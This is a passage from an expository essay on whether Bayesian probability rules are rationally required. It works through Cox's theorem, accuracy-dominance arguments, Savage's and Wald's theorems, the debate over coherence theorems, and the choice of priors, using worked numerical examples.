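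The doctor who jumped to 50% after Tuesday's positive test, when conditionalization called for 9.2%, may or may not have planned to respond that way. If she had decided on it on Monday, a bookmaker could have paid her $9.17 for a ticket that pays $100 if the patient is ill, with his money refunded if the test is negative. After a positive result, he would sell the ticket back to her for $50. With a suitable side bet on the test, she would lose about $4 whatever the result. If she had no plan and jumped to 50% out of alarm, the bookmaker couldn't have been sure on Monday of making a profit. A Bayesian who thinks her jump was irrational in that case needs a different argument.

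## Cox's derivation of probability from rules for plausible reasoning

The physicist Richard Cox defended the rules of probability without mentioning bets. In an article of 1946 and a later book, he asked how a person could grade the plausibility of claims if the grades had to agree with ordinary logic and with one another. He concluded that only the rules of probability meet these requirements, although the grades may be written on a different scale. Jaynes built his *Probability Theory* on this result. The computer scientist Kevin Van Horn explains in the forum post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* that Jaynes used it to argue that probability theory is the only workable way to extend deductive logic to degrees of certainty.

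In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) argues that all probable inference can be "reduced to one harmonious scheme". He is replying to the Victorian logician John Venn, who doubted that the same laws cover testimony, memory, long calculations and conflicting arguments. Cox thought these cases had a good deal in common. A longer bank statement has more chances for a slip that spoils the final balance, just as a longer run of luck at cards has more chances to be broken. The medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville wrote that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat. To believe him, we must think it probable that he was remembering and not inventing and, supposing he was remembering, that his memory was sound.

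### The assumptions

Write (A | X) for the plausibility of A given the information X. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, sets out the assumptions in detail. The main ones are:

1. *One number.* (A | X) is a single real number, and a higher number means greater plausibility.
2. *Negation.* The plausibility of A fixes that of not-A. So (not-A | X) = S[(A | X)] for some function S, which never rises when the plausibility of A rises.
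3. *Conjunction.* (A and B | X) = F[(A | X), (B | A, X)] for some continuous function F. If either input rises, F rises too, unless the other input is the value for impossibility.
4. *Agreement.* Logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility on the same information, so two correct ways of working out a plausibility must give the same number.

The derivation so far doesn't assume that F is multiplication or that S(x) is 1 − x. F needs the plausibility of B *given A* because the separate plausibilities of A and B don't determine the plausibility of "A and B". *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), a draft chapter of Jaynes's book, illustrates this with eye color. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that they have a brown right eye, but very implausible that they have both.

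### How F becomes multiplication

Take three propositions, and let x = (A | X), y = (B | A, X) and z = (C | A, B, X). There are two ways to work out the plausibility that all three are true. A person can combine A with B to get F(x, y), and then bring in C to get F(F(x, y), z). Or they can suppose that A is true, combine B with C to get F(y, z), and then bring in A to get F(x, F(y, z)). Since "(A and B) and C" is logically equivalent to "A and (B and C)", the answers must agree:

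F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

A function with this property is called associative. Averaging isn't associative, because if x, y and z are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, averaging x and y first and then averaging the result with z gives 0.55, while starting with y and z gives 0.65.

Addition is associative, just like multiplication. Suppose Omar grades each claim by how many heads in a row would surprise him as much as learning that the claim is true, and puts a minus sign in front. If A has a grade of −3, and B has a grade of −2 given A, then "A and B" has a grade of −5, so Omar's F is addition. If he replaces each grade n with 2 to the power n, the grades become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/32, and F becomes multiplication, so his original grades were probabilities expressed in different units.

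The proof constructs a scale like Omar's for every F that meets the assumptions. Suppose a plausibility *a*, between impossibility and certainty, is one step down from certainty. Then F(a, a) is two steps down, and combining that with *a* again gives a plausibility three steps down. Because F is associative, the grouping doesn't matter, so combining a plausibility three steps down with one two steps down always gives one five steps down. Continuity allows half steps, quarter steps and so on. Applying F therefore amounts to adding steps, and Omar's trick turns the addition into multiplication. On the new scale, certainty is 1, impossibility is 0, and the plausibility of "A and B" is that of A times that of B given A, which is the usual formula for conditional credence, rearranged.

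The rule for negation comes from calculating the same plausibility in two ways. Let A be "the die shows a six" and B "the die shows an even number", with plausibilities x and y on the new scale, and let S(x) be the plausibility of not-A. We can calculate the plausibility of an even number other than six from either B or not-A. If we start from B, the plausibility of a six given an even number is x/y, so the result is y × S(x/y). If we start from not-A, the plausibility of an odd number given "not a six" is S(y)/S(x), so the result is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)). Cox showed that the two results always agree only if xʳ + S(x)ʳ = 1 for some number r. Using xʳ in place of x leaves the multiplication rule unchanged and makes the plausibilities of A and not-A add up to 1. The addition rule for exclusive alternatives follows, because "A or B" is the negation of "neither A nor B".

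So anyone who wants different rules has to reject an assumption, such as the requirement that F rise whenever either input does. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a system in which F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y, so that several claims together are as plausible as the least plausible of them. This F is associative, but combining *a* with itself gives *a* again, so there are no steps to count and no change of scale turns F into multiplication. The system also makes ten heads in a row as plausible as one, so it seems unsuitable for reasoning about coin tosses.

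### Halpern's twelve possibilities

The proof has a gap. The two calculations prove associativity only for numbers x, y and z that are the plausibilities of some sequence of propositions, but the change of scale requires F to be associative for all numbers in the range. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) shows that this gap matters when there are finitely many possibilities.

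Halpern's example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Call the members of each group a, b and c. Each possibility has a weight, and plausibilities are at first just ratios of weights:

| Group | Weights of a, b, c | x: "a or b", given the group | y: a, given "a or b" | F(x, y): a, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
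| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | just under 3/19 |

(He also multiplies the weights in the later groups by large factors, which leaves these ratios unchanged.) In the last row, x times y is exactly 3/19. But whenever all of group 4 is still possible, Halpern moves a tiny amount of weight from a to b, so the plausibility of a falls just below 3/19.

The result of combining 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 depends on which pair is combined first. Combining 11/19 with 5/11 gives 5/19 (group 2), and combining that with 3/5 gives just under 3/19 (group 4). Combining 5/11 with 3/5 first gives 3/11 (group 1), and combining 11/19 with that gives exactly 3/19 (group 3). So F is not associative, and no change of scale can turn Halpern's system into probability theory, even though F is smooth and increasing and S(x) is 1 − x. Nobody using the system would get two answers to one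 question, because no three propositions in it have the plausibilities 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in succession.

This is hardly a sensible way to think. If someone bet according to these plausibilities, a bookmaker could exploit the mismatch in group 4 with a refundable ticket like the one Nora bought. But Cox's argument was supposed to work without appealing to betting.

Halpern first wrote that Cox had overlooked the problem. He withdrew this in a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, because Cox's 1946 article explicitly assumes that F is associative for all numbers. Halpern thinks this assumption makes the theorem less persuasive, because logic gives a reason for F to be associative only when there are propositions with the plausibilities in question.

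### Repairs to the theorem

The mathematician Jeff Paris closed the gap in 1994 by adding a density assumption: for any three numbers from 0 to 1, some chain of propositions has successive plausibilities as close to them as you like. No finite set of propositions can satisfy this, so the resulting theorem doesn't apply even to rolling a pair of dice, as Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*.

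Van Horn defends a similar assumption by arguing that a logic of plausible reasoning, like deductive logic, should work for every subject, so it must be able to handle three unrelated propositions with more or less any plausibilities. He adds that even a single proposition can take a continuous range of plausibilities as the information varies. For example, if all you know about a point is that it lies on the edge of a right triangle of a certain width and height, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller.

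Terenin and Draper instead require that F still work when a person considers repetitions of the same situation. Three separate repetitions of Halpern's example would supply the missing propositions, with plausibilities of 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and his F would then give two different answers to the same question. Their version covers the dice. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, starts over from four properties of deductive logic that any extension of it should keep. One is that defining a new symbol doesn't affect propositions that don't contain it. He also arrives at probability theory, for finite sets.

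These repairs suit strong Bayesians, who want rules for every subject, not just one finite problem. Halpern still objects that versions relying on density exclude beliefs with only finitely many grades. Van Horn sees no reason to want such beliefs, but some people may have nothing finer. If someone can only distinguish "unlikely", "even" and "likely", a defender of the theorem has to say that precise grades are an ideal for them, which the theorem doesn't establish.

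### Why a single number?

If plausibilities are real numbers, then for any two propositions, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. In *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, the Cambridge machine-learning researchers Bruinsma, Foong and Turner call this perhaps the most controversial assumption of all. They ask why it should hold for two propositions about which a person is truly ignorant or has not yet formed an opinion.

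Some theories of uncertainty reject the assumption that a single number can represent how plausible a proposition is. The statistician Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions, which uses two numbers, one for how far a person believes a proposition A and one for how far they doubt it. Someone with no evidence about life around the star Sirius can have zero belief that it exists and zero belief that it doesn't. This also violates the assumption about negation, since belief in A doesn't determine belief in not-A. Theories that represent belief by a set of probability functions also reject the single number.

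Shafer argued that one number can't represent ignorance. If the options are "life" and "no life", dividing the probability equally gives life 1/2. If they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", it gives life 1/3. Van Horn replies that these are different states of information, because anyone who lists the three options already knows that life requires planets. This explains why the two answers can differ, but it doesn't show that an ignorant person must have a precise answer. Van Horn also argues that a single number is the simplest choice and fits easily with maximizing expected value. That is a good practical reason to use probabilities, but it doesn't make the alternatives irrational. Van Horn admits that he can't make a compelling case for every assumption, and notes that Philippe Smets derived belief functions from a rival list of assumptions. Halpern notes that Jaynes conceded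 in an appendix that plausibilities which can't all be ranked might be a reasonable alternative.

### Davis's objection

In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) grants all the assumptions for the sake of argument. He thinks people who build reasoning systems or model human thought can still learn very little from such theorems, because proving that some probabilistic model exists doesn't provide a useful one. A general model of k propositions needs up to 2ᵏ − 1 separate numbers.

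Suppose job applicants take a ten-question test with a pass mark of five. Of those who pass, 90% get an offer, and of those who fail, 90% don't. Alice's program predicts an offer for anyone who gets at least five answers right, and it is correct 90% of the time. Bob builds a probabilistic model with a separate number for each of the 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers, and he needs about a million results to estimate them. Doug writes down Alice's rule and adds that it holds with probability 0.9. Doug's model is probabilistic and manageable, but it has almost no advantage over Alice's.

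Coherent models can also be absurd. A psychologist shows people photographs of Catholic priests, all of them men, and asks how likely it is that every priest is male. One prior gives 10% to "all male" and 10% to "all female", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, it leads to a credence of about 60% in "all male". Another prior treats the sex of each of the 400,000 priests as a separate toss of a fair coin. Each photograph gives information about only one priest, so someone with this prior would have to see nearly all of them before expecting the rest to be male. This prior is unreasonable for priests but about right for babies born in Brazil last year. Davis argues that someone who used it for priests would be far more irrational, in the ordinary sense, than people who break the axioms by thinking "A and B" more probable than A.

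None of this refutes probabilism. Davis agrees that someone with a well-founded probabilistic model will generally do better applying the rules of probability to it than using some other arithmetic. Yudkowsky could also approve of Alice's program, since he never claimed that the law was a recipe. The example of the priests is harder for the exclusivity thesis, because both priors are coherent and choosing between them takes knowledge about priests and babies that the axioms don't contain.

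### Plausibility given information, and learning

Cox's theorem does not cover learning. Every plausibility in it is relative to some information, but a person needn't have learned that information. Cox allows it to include assumptions made "for the argument's sake", even false ones. So (H | E, X), like a conditional credence, is only how plausible H is on the supposition of E.

The doctor who calculated 9.2% on Monday and jumped to 50% on Tuesday can therefore meet all of Cox's assumptions on both days, just as she satisfied the probability axioms. Bruinsma and colleagues illustrate consistency with the requirement that processing data all at once should give the same answer as processing them one at a time. Her plausibilities can meet this requirement on each day too, and the requirement doesn't forbid her to switch from one set of plausibilities to another.

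Jaynes had a further requirement that does. As Terenin and Draper list his conditions, a person who knows the same things in two settings must assign the same probabilities in both. If supposing something on Monday and knowing it on Tuesday can count as two such settings, the doctor has broken the rule. But this amounts to assuming conditionalization, and she could ask why she should accept it. She would have a reason if her information alone determined the correct plausibility of disease, because the correct figure would then be the same on both days. Jaynes hoped to find such figures with further principles, like maximum entropy. Cox's theorem doesn't determine them, since the man who is 99% confident that the moon is made of cheese satisfies all its assumptions.

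## Arguments from accuracy and from dominated decisions

The doctor and Nora might never bet on anything, but they presumably want their beliefs to be accurate. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) uses this aim to defend probabilism. A credence is more accurate the higher it is if the proposition is true, and the lower it is if the proposition is false. Joyce argues that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out.

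Joyce took the mathematics from a game that de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage had studied. A miser receives a dollar, announces a number for each of several propositions, and repays more of the dollar the further her numbers are from the truth. If her numbers break the axioms of probability, some other set of numbers would let her keep more of the dollar whichever propositions are true. Joyce kept the penalty but treated it as a measure of inaccuracy, so the argument no longer depends on anyone wanting money.

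### Scoring Nora's credences

Count a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, squares the gap between each credence and the truth and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. Nora had credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, and she does worse than someone with 0.725 and 0.275 whether or not A is true:

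| Credences in A and not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1525 | 0.5625 + 0.49 = 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The second pair is the coherent pair nearest to Nora's when her two credences are plotted as a point on a graph. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), the truth if A is true, to (0, 1), the truth if A is false. The point on this line nearest to Nora's is (0.725, 0.275), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either end is therefore the new point's squared distance from that end plus 0.00125, the square of the distance she moved. The move thus reduces her squared distance from the truth by 0.00125 whether A is true or false.

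The same construction works for any finite number of propositions. Coherent credences, by contrast, are never dominated under the Brier score. The argument for probabilism then needs two premises. The first is that the Brier score, or a relevantly similar measure, is the right measure of accuracy. The second is that it is irrational to keep dominated credences when an undominated alternative dominates them.

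### Which scores are allowed?

If the gaps are added up without being squared, incoherent credences can dominate coherent ones. Suppose three horses are running and exactly one will win. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in each horse would score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while someone with incoherent credences of zero in all three would score 1, whichever horse won. Under the Brier score, the coherent person gets 2/3 and the other still gets 1.

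Defenders of the argument rule out the simpler score by requiring strict propriety, which means that a coherent person must expect their own credences to score better than any others. The Brier score passes. If someone's credence in A is p, the penalty they expect for a credence of x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when x = p. Under the unsquared score, someone who gives a horse a 1/3 chance expects a penalty of 4/9 for saying so and only 1/3 for giving it no chance at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the argument for probabilism works for every score that is strictly proper and varies continuously with the credences.

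In 2009 Joyce defended the requirement that a measure of accuracy be strictly proper by arguing that any coherent set of credences could be the only rational response to some evidence. Someone might learn, for example, that those numbers are the objective chances. If an alternative had equally good expected accuracy, calculated from those credences, the person could rationally switch to it, so the original credences wouldn't be the only rational response. Hájek objected that some credences couldn't match any chances, and a claim about ethics or mathematics may not have a chance at all.

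The argument may also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* describes a mischievous god who convinces someone that certain incoherent credences are the only rational response to their evidence. By reasoning like Joyce's, those credences should also be undominated on a good score. The natural reply, that incoherent credences are never rational, assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

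Pettigrew gave a different argument in his book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), and later improved it with Robbie Williams. It starts from Ramsey's remark that if someone is going to have the same credence that each yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best credence is the proportion that are. Pettigrew and Williams generalize this to any set of propositions, requiring that the single credence with the best total score be the proportion of them that are true. For the horses, one of the three propositions is true, so the best single credence is 1/3, whereas a credence of zero gets the best unsquared score. They also require a score to be continuous and to add up the scores of separate credences. The scores that meet these conditions are exactly the continuous, additive, strictly proper ones. This is a better starting point than Joyce's because it doesn't mention coherence, but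 someone who prefers the unsquared score could still reject it.

### Does Nora have a reason to move?

Suppose Nora accepts the Brier score and wants to repair her credences. If she is sure of her 0.75 in A, she would naturally lower her credence in not-A to 0.25. But her new credences don't dominate her old ones, because they score 1.125 if A is false, which is worse than her original 1.0525. The theorem guarantees that some other credences dominate her original ones, but those may not be the credences her evidence supports.

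Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson turned this into an objection. In their example, someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, every pair of credences that dominates theirs includes a credence in heads other than 0.7, which conflicts with what they know. So perhaps this person may keep the dominated credences. That seems too permissive, because the known chance of heads also makes 0.3 the obvious credence in tails.

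Which alternative is better can also depend on the score, and a change of credences that is safe by one strictly proper score may risk a large penalty by another. Someone who doesn't know which score is right could then reasonably keep their current credences. This problem disappears if only one score is legitimate, but the arguments for singling out the Brier score are weaker than the arguments for strictly proper scores in general.

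A third problem arises when beliefs affect the facts. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If you have credences of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he will make X true, and your score will be 0.05. If you have any other credences, he will make X false when your credence in X is above 0.5 and true when it isn't, so anyone with coherent credences will score at least 0.5. Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that the incoherent credences are the rational ones here. So even on their view, the accuracy argument supports probabilism only where a person's credences don't affect whether the propositions they concern are true.

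### Planning to conditionalize

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, extended this approach to cover learning. They proved that, under a strictly proper score, a person should expect their credences to be most accurate if they plan to respond to evidence by conditionalization.

The doctor's figures show why. Of every 981 patients who test positive, 90 are ill. If she plans to be 50% confident of disease after every positive result, her credence in disease will incur a penalty of 0.25 each time, or about 245 in total. If she plans to be 9.2% confident, the penalty will be large for each of the 90 sick patients and tiny for each of the 891 healthy ones, for a total of about 82, which is the lowest possible with any fixed credence.

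For a single patient, though, the 50% plan might do better. If the patient is ill, its penalty is 0.25, compared with about 0.82 for the 9.2% plan. Conditionalization does better only on average, weighted by the doctor's own prior. Some decision theorists reject the rule of maximizing an average and allow people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that conditionalization is not always the best plan for such people.

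Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, avoid averages by scoring the prior and the plan together. Recall that Nora has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but plans to adopt a credence of 0.5 in H if she learns E. Compare her with a rival who has a credence of 0.5 in E and 8/15 (about 0.53) in H given E, and who plans to conditionalize. There are three possibilities. Taking the Brier score of each woman's credences in all three, once before and once after she learns whether E is true, and adding the two scores gives:

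| | E and H | E without H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1.280 | 1.480 | 0.380 |
| Her rival | 1.278 | 1.478 | 0.376 |

Pettigrew and Briggs prove that for every combination of a prior with a plan that departs from conditionalization, some rival combination is more accurate in every case. They also claim that people who are coherent and conditionalize are never dominated in this way, but Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in that claim. If someone gives a proposition E zero credence, the formula for conditional credence doesn't restrict how they respond to learning E, so they could plan an absurd response and still count as conditionalizing. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring people to plan to be certain of whatever they learn.

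The theorem shows that the combination of Nora's prior and plan is flawed, so she could also fix this by keeping her plan and changing her prior. Nor does it rule out changing her mind later. Pettigrew and Briggs compare this to a person who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind and sells them to a friend at a small loss. Never buying them would have been better, but selling may still be rational. If a doctor had no plan on Monday and jumped to 50% on Tuesday, some other pair of credences would have been more accurate over the two days. Whether that makes her irrational depends on whether accuracy over time matters or only accuracy at each time, and Pettigrew and Briggs say they are not sure how to settle this.

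### Mistakes about what one has learned

Greaves and Wallace's proof assumes that exactly one proposition on a list is true, and that a person will learn that one and no other on the list. Schoenfield (2017) drops this assumption in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* and shows that, in general, someone who learns P should expect to be most accurate by conditionalizing on the proposition *that they learned P*.

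In Schoenfield's example, a listener turns on the radio and learns that it is raining in Singapore. If the radio had produced only static, it could have been raining there without the listener learning it. Conditionalizing on having learned of the rain, rather than just on the rain, takes into account what the report reveals about the radio.

The difference is greater if a person can receive false information. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and expects to receive the information "It is raining" on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry ones. Conditionalizing on rain makes the listener certain of it, with an expected penalty of 0.1. Conditionalizing on having received the information gives a credence of 0.9, with an expected penalty of 0.09.

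Bayesians can reply that the listener's real evidence was the report, or the experience of hearing it. But Schoenfield points out that people can miss features of their own experience, such as a newsreader's accent. The rule she derives also requires anyone who learns P to be certain that they learned P. The accuracy argument therefore supports ordinary conditionalization only for people who can be sure in advance that they will learn a proposition from the list if and only if it is true.

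### Savage's theorem

Savage's defence of probability starts from preferences between actions. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes a man making an omelette. The man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequence of each act depends on whether the egg is good. For example, if he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten.

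Savage doesn't assume that the cook has credences or that he values outcomes on a numerical scale. He assumes only that the cook's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, of which these are the most important:

1. *Ordering.* Of any two acts, the cook prefers one or is indifferent between them, and his preferences are transitive.
2. *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same consequences in some states of the world, his preference between them depends only on the other states.
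3. *Stable values.* How he ranks consequences doesn't depend on which state is the actual one.
4. *Stable bets.* If he would rather win a prize on A than on B, he would still rather bet on A if the prize were different.
5. *Fine divisions.* He can divide the states into events as improbable as he likes, for instance by imagining a long series of coin tosses.

By the theorem, there is then exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, such that the cook always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. His preferences between bets determine the probabilities. Ten tosses of a coin he regards as fair have 1,024 possible sequences. If he would rather win a prize when the egg is good than when the tosses produce one of 700 listed sequences, but would rather bet on 701 sequences than on the egg,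 his probability for a good egg is between 68.3% and 68.5%. More tosses narrow the range.

Many people's preferences violate the sure-thing principle. In a problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, a lottery has 100 tickets. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. They then choose again, except that tickets 12 to 100 now pay nothing under either option. Many take the certain million the first time and the gamble the second, although the only change was to tickets that pay the same under both options. Savage initially made these choices himself, but decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to value certainty this way. If they are right, his axioms describe only one kind of rational person.

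### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a related result by comparing methods of making decisions from data. A decision rule says what to do for each possible set of data. Wald judged a rule by its risk, the average loss it would lead to in each possible state of the world. For the doctor's test, with a loss of 1 for each mistake, the risks are:

| Rule | Risk if the patient is ill | Risk if the patient is healthy |
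|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Treat nobody | 1 | 0 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Following the test dominates tossing a coin, but no rule in the table dominates any of the first three. Each of these three is also a Bayes rule, meaning that it minimizes average risk when the risks are weighted by some prior. Treating nobody is best if the prior probability of disease is below about 9%, following the test is best if it is between about 9% and 90%, and treating everyone is best if it is higher.

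More generally, every undominated rule is best for some prior. Each rule can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two risks. Since a doctor can also choose between rules at random, the points fill a convex region, one without dents. An undominated rule lies on the lower-left edge of this region, where neither risk can fall without the other rising. A straight line can be drawn through that point with the whole region on one side, and the slope of the line gives a prior for which the rule is best.

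With more states, the ruler becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that under weak conditions, for every rule that isn't a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well. With infinitely many states, the class may have to include limits of Bayes rules. For example, the ordinary average of some measurements with bell-shaped errors is an undominated estimate of the true value. It is the limit of the best estimates as the prior becomes more and more spread out, though it isn't the best estimate for any genuine prior.

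### Acting as if one had a prior

A nurse who follows a card saying "treat if the test is positive" acts like someone with a prior between 9% and 90%, but she needn't have any opinion about how common the disease is. She also acts like someone with a prior of 1% who considers a missed case between 10 and 900 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Wald's theorem implies that some prior fits her rule, but not that she has that prior, that it is reasonable, or that she should calculate with it.

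Savage's theorem yields a single probability function because it assumes preferences about a vast range of acts. But the cook's credences may still differ from those probabilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit incoherent credences combined with a different way of making decisions. Suppose another cook's credences are the squares of Savage's probabilities, and he takes their square roots before working out which act is best. He will make exactly the same choices. To show that he is irrational, a Bayesian has to argue that credences should guide action through ordinary expected utility.

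Strong Bayesians can still take these results as support for laws over tools, since the laws were never meant as instructions for calculating. On their view, Wald showed that even a frequentist who wants undominated rules must end up with Bayes rules or their limits. This supports their view, but it doesn't establish the exclusivity thesis. A statistician might choose the test because it keeps both error rates at or below 10%. That a matching prior exists doesn't mean the prior makes the rule good. Some undominated rules are also terrible. Suppose a man always estimates that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, whatever the data. He is a Bayesian whose prior puts all its probability on 70%, and his rule is undominated because no other rule can do better if he is right.

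### Must people be able to rank everything?

People who write about AI often cite results like these as "coherence theorems", which they take to show that anyone who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows this. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known candidate, that a person's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. One of these is completeness, which requires that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Savage's ordering axiom includes completeness too, and Wald's losses are numbers from the start, so any two can be compared. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so unlike Savage's it can't be an argument for probabilism.

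Suppose Lena can't rank a job as a teacher against a job as a violinist. She isn't indifferent, because adding $1,000 to the teacher's salary wouldn't make her prefer teaching. If she swapped the better-paid teaching job for the violinist's job, and then swapped that for the teaching job at the lower salary, she would end up with a dominated outcome, the same job for $1,000 less. But she doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that someone like Lena can avoid dominated outcomes, without ranking the two careers, by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down.

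One commenter replied that by the same reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions that people can reject. Thornley answered that *There are no coherence theorems* takes its definition of "coherence theorem" from earlier authors, and that its claim is true on that definition. This part of the dispute is mostly about what the term means. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) replies with a new theorem, for a world in which each action determines what happens next. Since nothing in that world is uncertain, the theorem can't show that anyone needs probabilities.

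Lena's policy requires her to remember what she has turned down, and two people with the same tastes and options may have to choose differently because of their pasts. These drawbacks may be a reason to prefer complete preferences, but they are a much weaker criticism than saying that she will lose money for nothing. Completeness therefore needs a separate argument, just as Cox's assumption that a single number can measure plausibility did.

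### Small worlds

Savage didn't think people could apply his theory to everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to list every possible state of the world and every policy they might follow for the rest of their life, and to choose one policy now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because it is so far beyond human powers, and added that people couldn't plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way.

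He therefore meant his theory for what he called small worlds, simplified decision problems that leave out most distinctions. The omelette problem has two states, a good egg and a rotten one, and leaves out whether the guests will arrive and whether the cook will need the saucer later. Within this small world, the cook can consider every act and every state. In a larger one, even "a six-egg omelette" has uncertain consequences, since it might make everyone ill.

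This simplification can affect the probabilities. Savage showed that preferences in a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield different probabilities from those the same person would have in a more detailed world. So meeting the axioms doesn't show that the cook has divided up his problem well. Savage had no rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience for which nobody could state complete general principles.

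## Where prior probabilities come from

None of these theorems determines which credences a person should start with, yet people with different starting points can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose Ruth and Sam spend a day in the field and see a hundred ravens, all of them black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that coherence doesn't settle how confident they should be that the next raven will be black. Before setting out, each of them considered three hypotheses:

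| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Every raven we see will be black | 9% | 1% |
| The first hundred will be black and the rest white | 1% | 9% |
| Each raven is black or white at random, like a coin toss | 90% | 90% |
| Credence that raven 101 will be black, before the trip | 54% | 46% |
| The same credence after a hundred black ravens | 90% | 10% |

The hundred black ravens practically rule out the coin-toss hypothesis, under which such a run had a chance of less than one in 10³⁰. The run had a probability of 1 under each of the other two hypotheses, so the ratio between them stays at 9 to 1 for Ruth and 1 to 9 for Sam. Ruth and Sam both have coherent credences and conditionalized correctly, but the same ravens raised Ruth's credence and lowered Sam's. With other ratios, their credences could have ended up almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

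### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Subjective Bayesians, such as de Finetti and Savage, hold that any coherent prior is permissible. On their view, Sam has an odd opinion but hasn't reasoned badly. Some of them compare Bayesianism to deductive logic, which determines what follows from premises but not which premises to accept. This position is consistent, but most people would say that Sam generalizes badly from what he sees. If they are right, his case is a problem for the exclusivity thesis, as Davis's example of the priests was.

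Objective Bayesians think some priors are better than others because they are free from bias. Many accept the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in two propositions if the evidence supports neither more than the other. Under this principle, someone who knows only that a die has six similar faces should have a credence of 1/6 that any given face will land up. Subjective Bayesians allow these credences but don't require them.

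The principle is harder to apply to the ravens because there is more than one way to spread credence evenly. Giving equal credence to every possible sequence of colours for 101 ravens amounts to a coin toss for each bird, like the coin toss for each priest, so after a hundred black ravens the credence that the next is black would still be 50%. A person could instead give equal credence to every possible *number* of black ravens, from 0 to 101, and divide each number's share equally among the sequences with that number. After a hundred black ravens, their credence that the next is black would rise to 101/102, or about 99%.

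The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that two sentences should have the same prior if they differ only in which names are attached to which things. This rule excludes Sam's prior, because his switch from black to white depends on the order of the birds. But it allows both even priors, so it doesn't settle whether to expect another black raven. Critics also object that the results of Carnap's approach depend too much on the choice of language.

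### The cube factory

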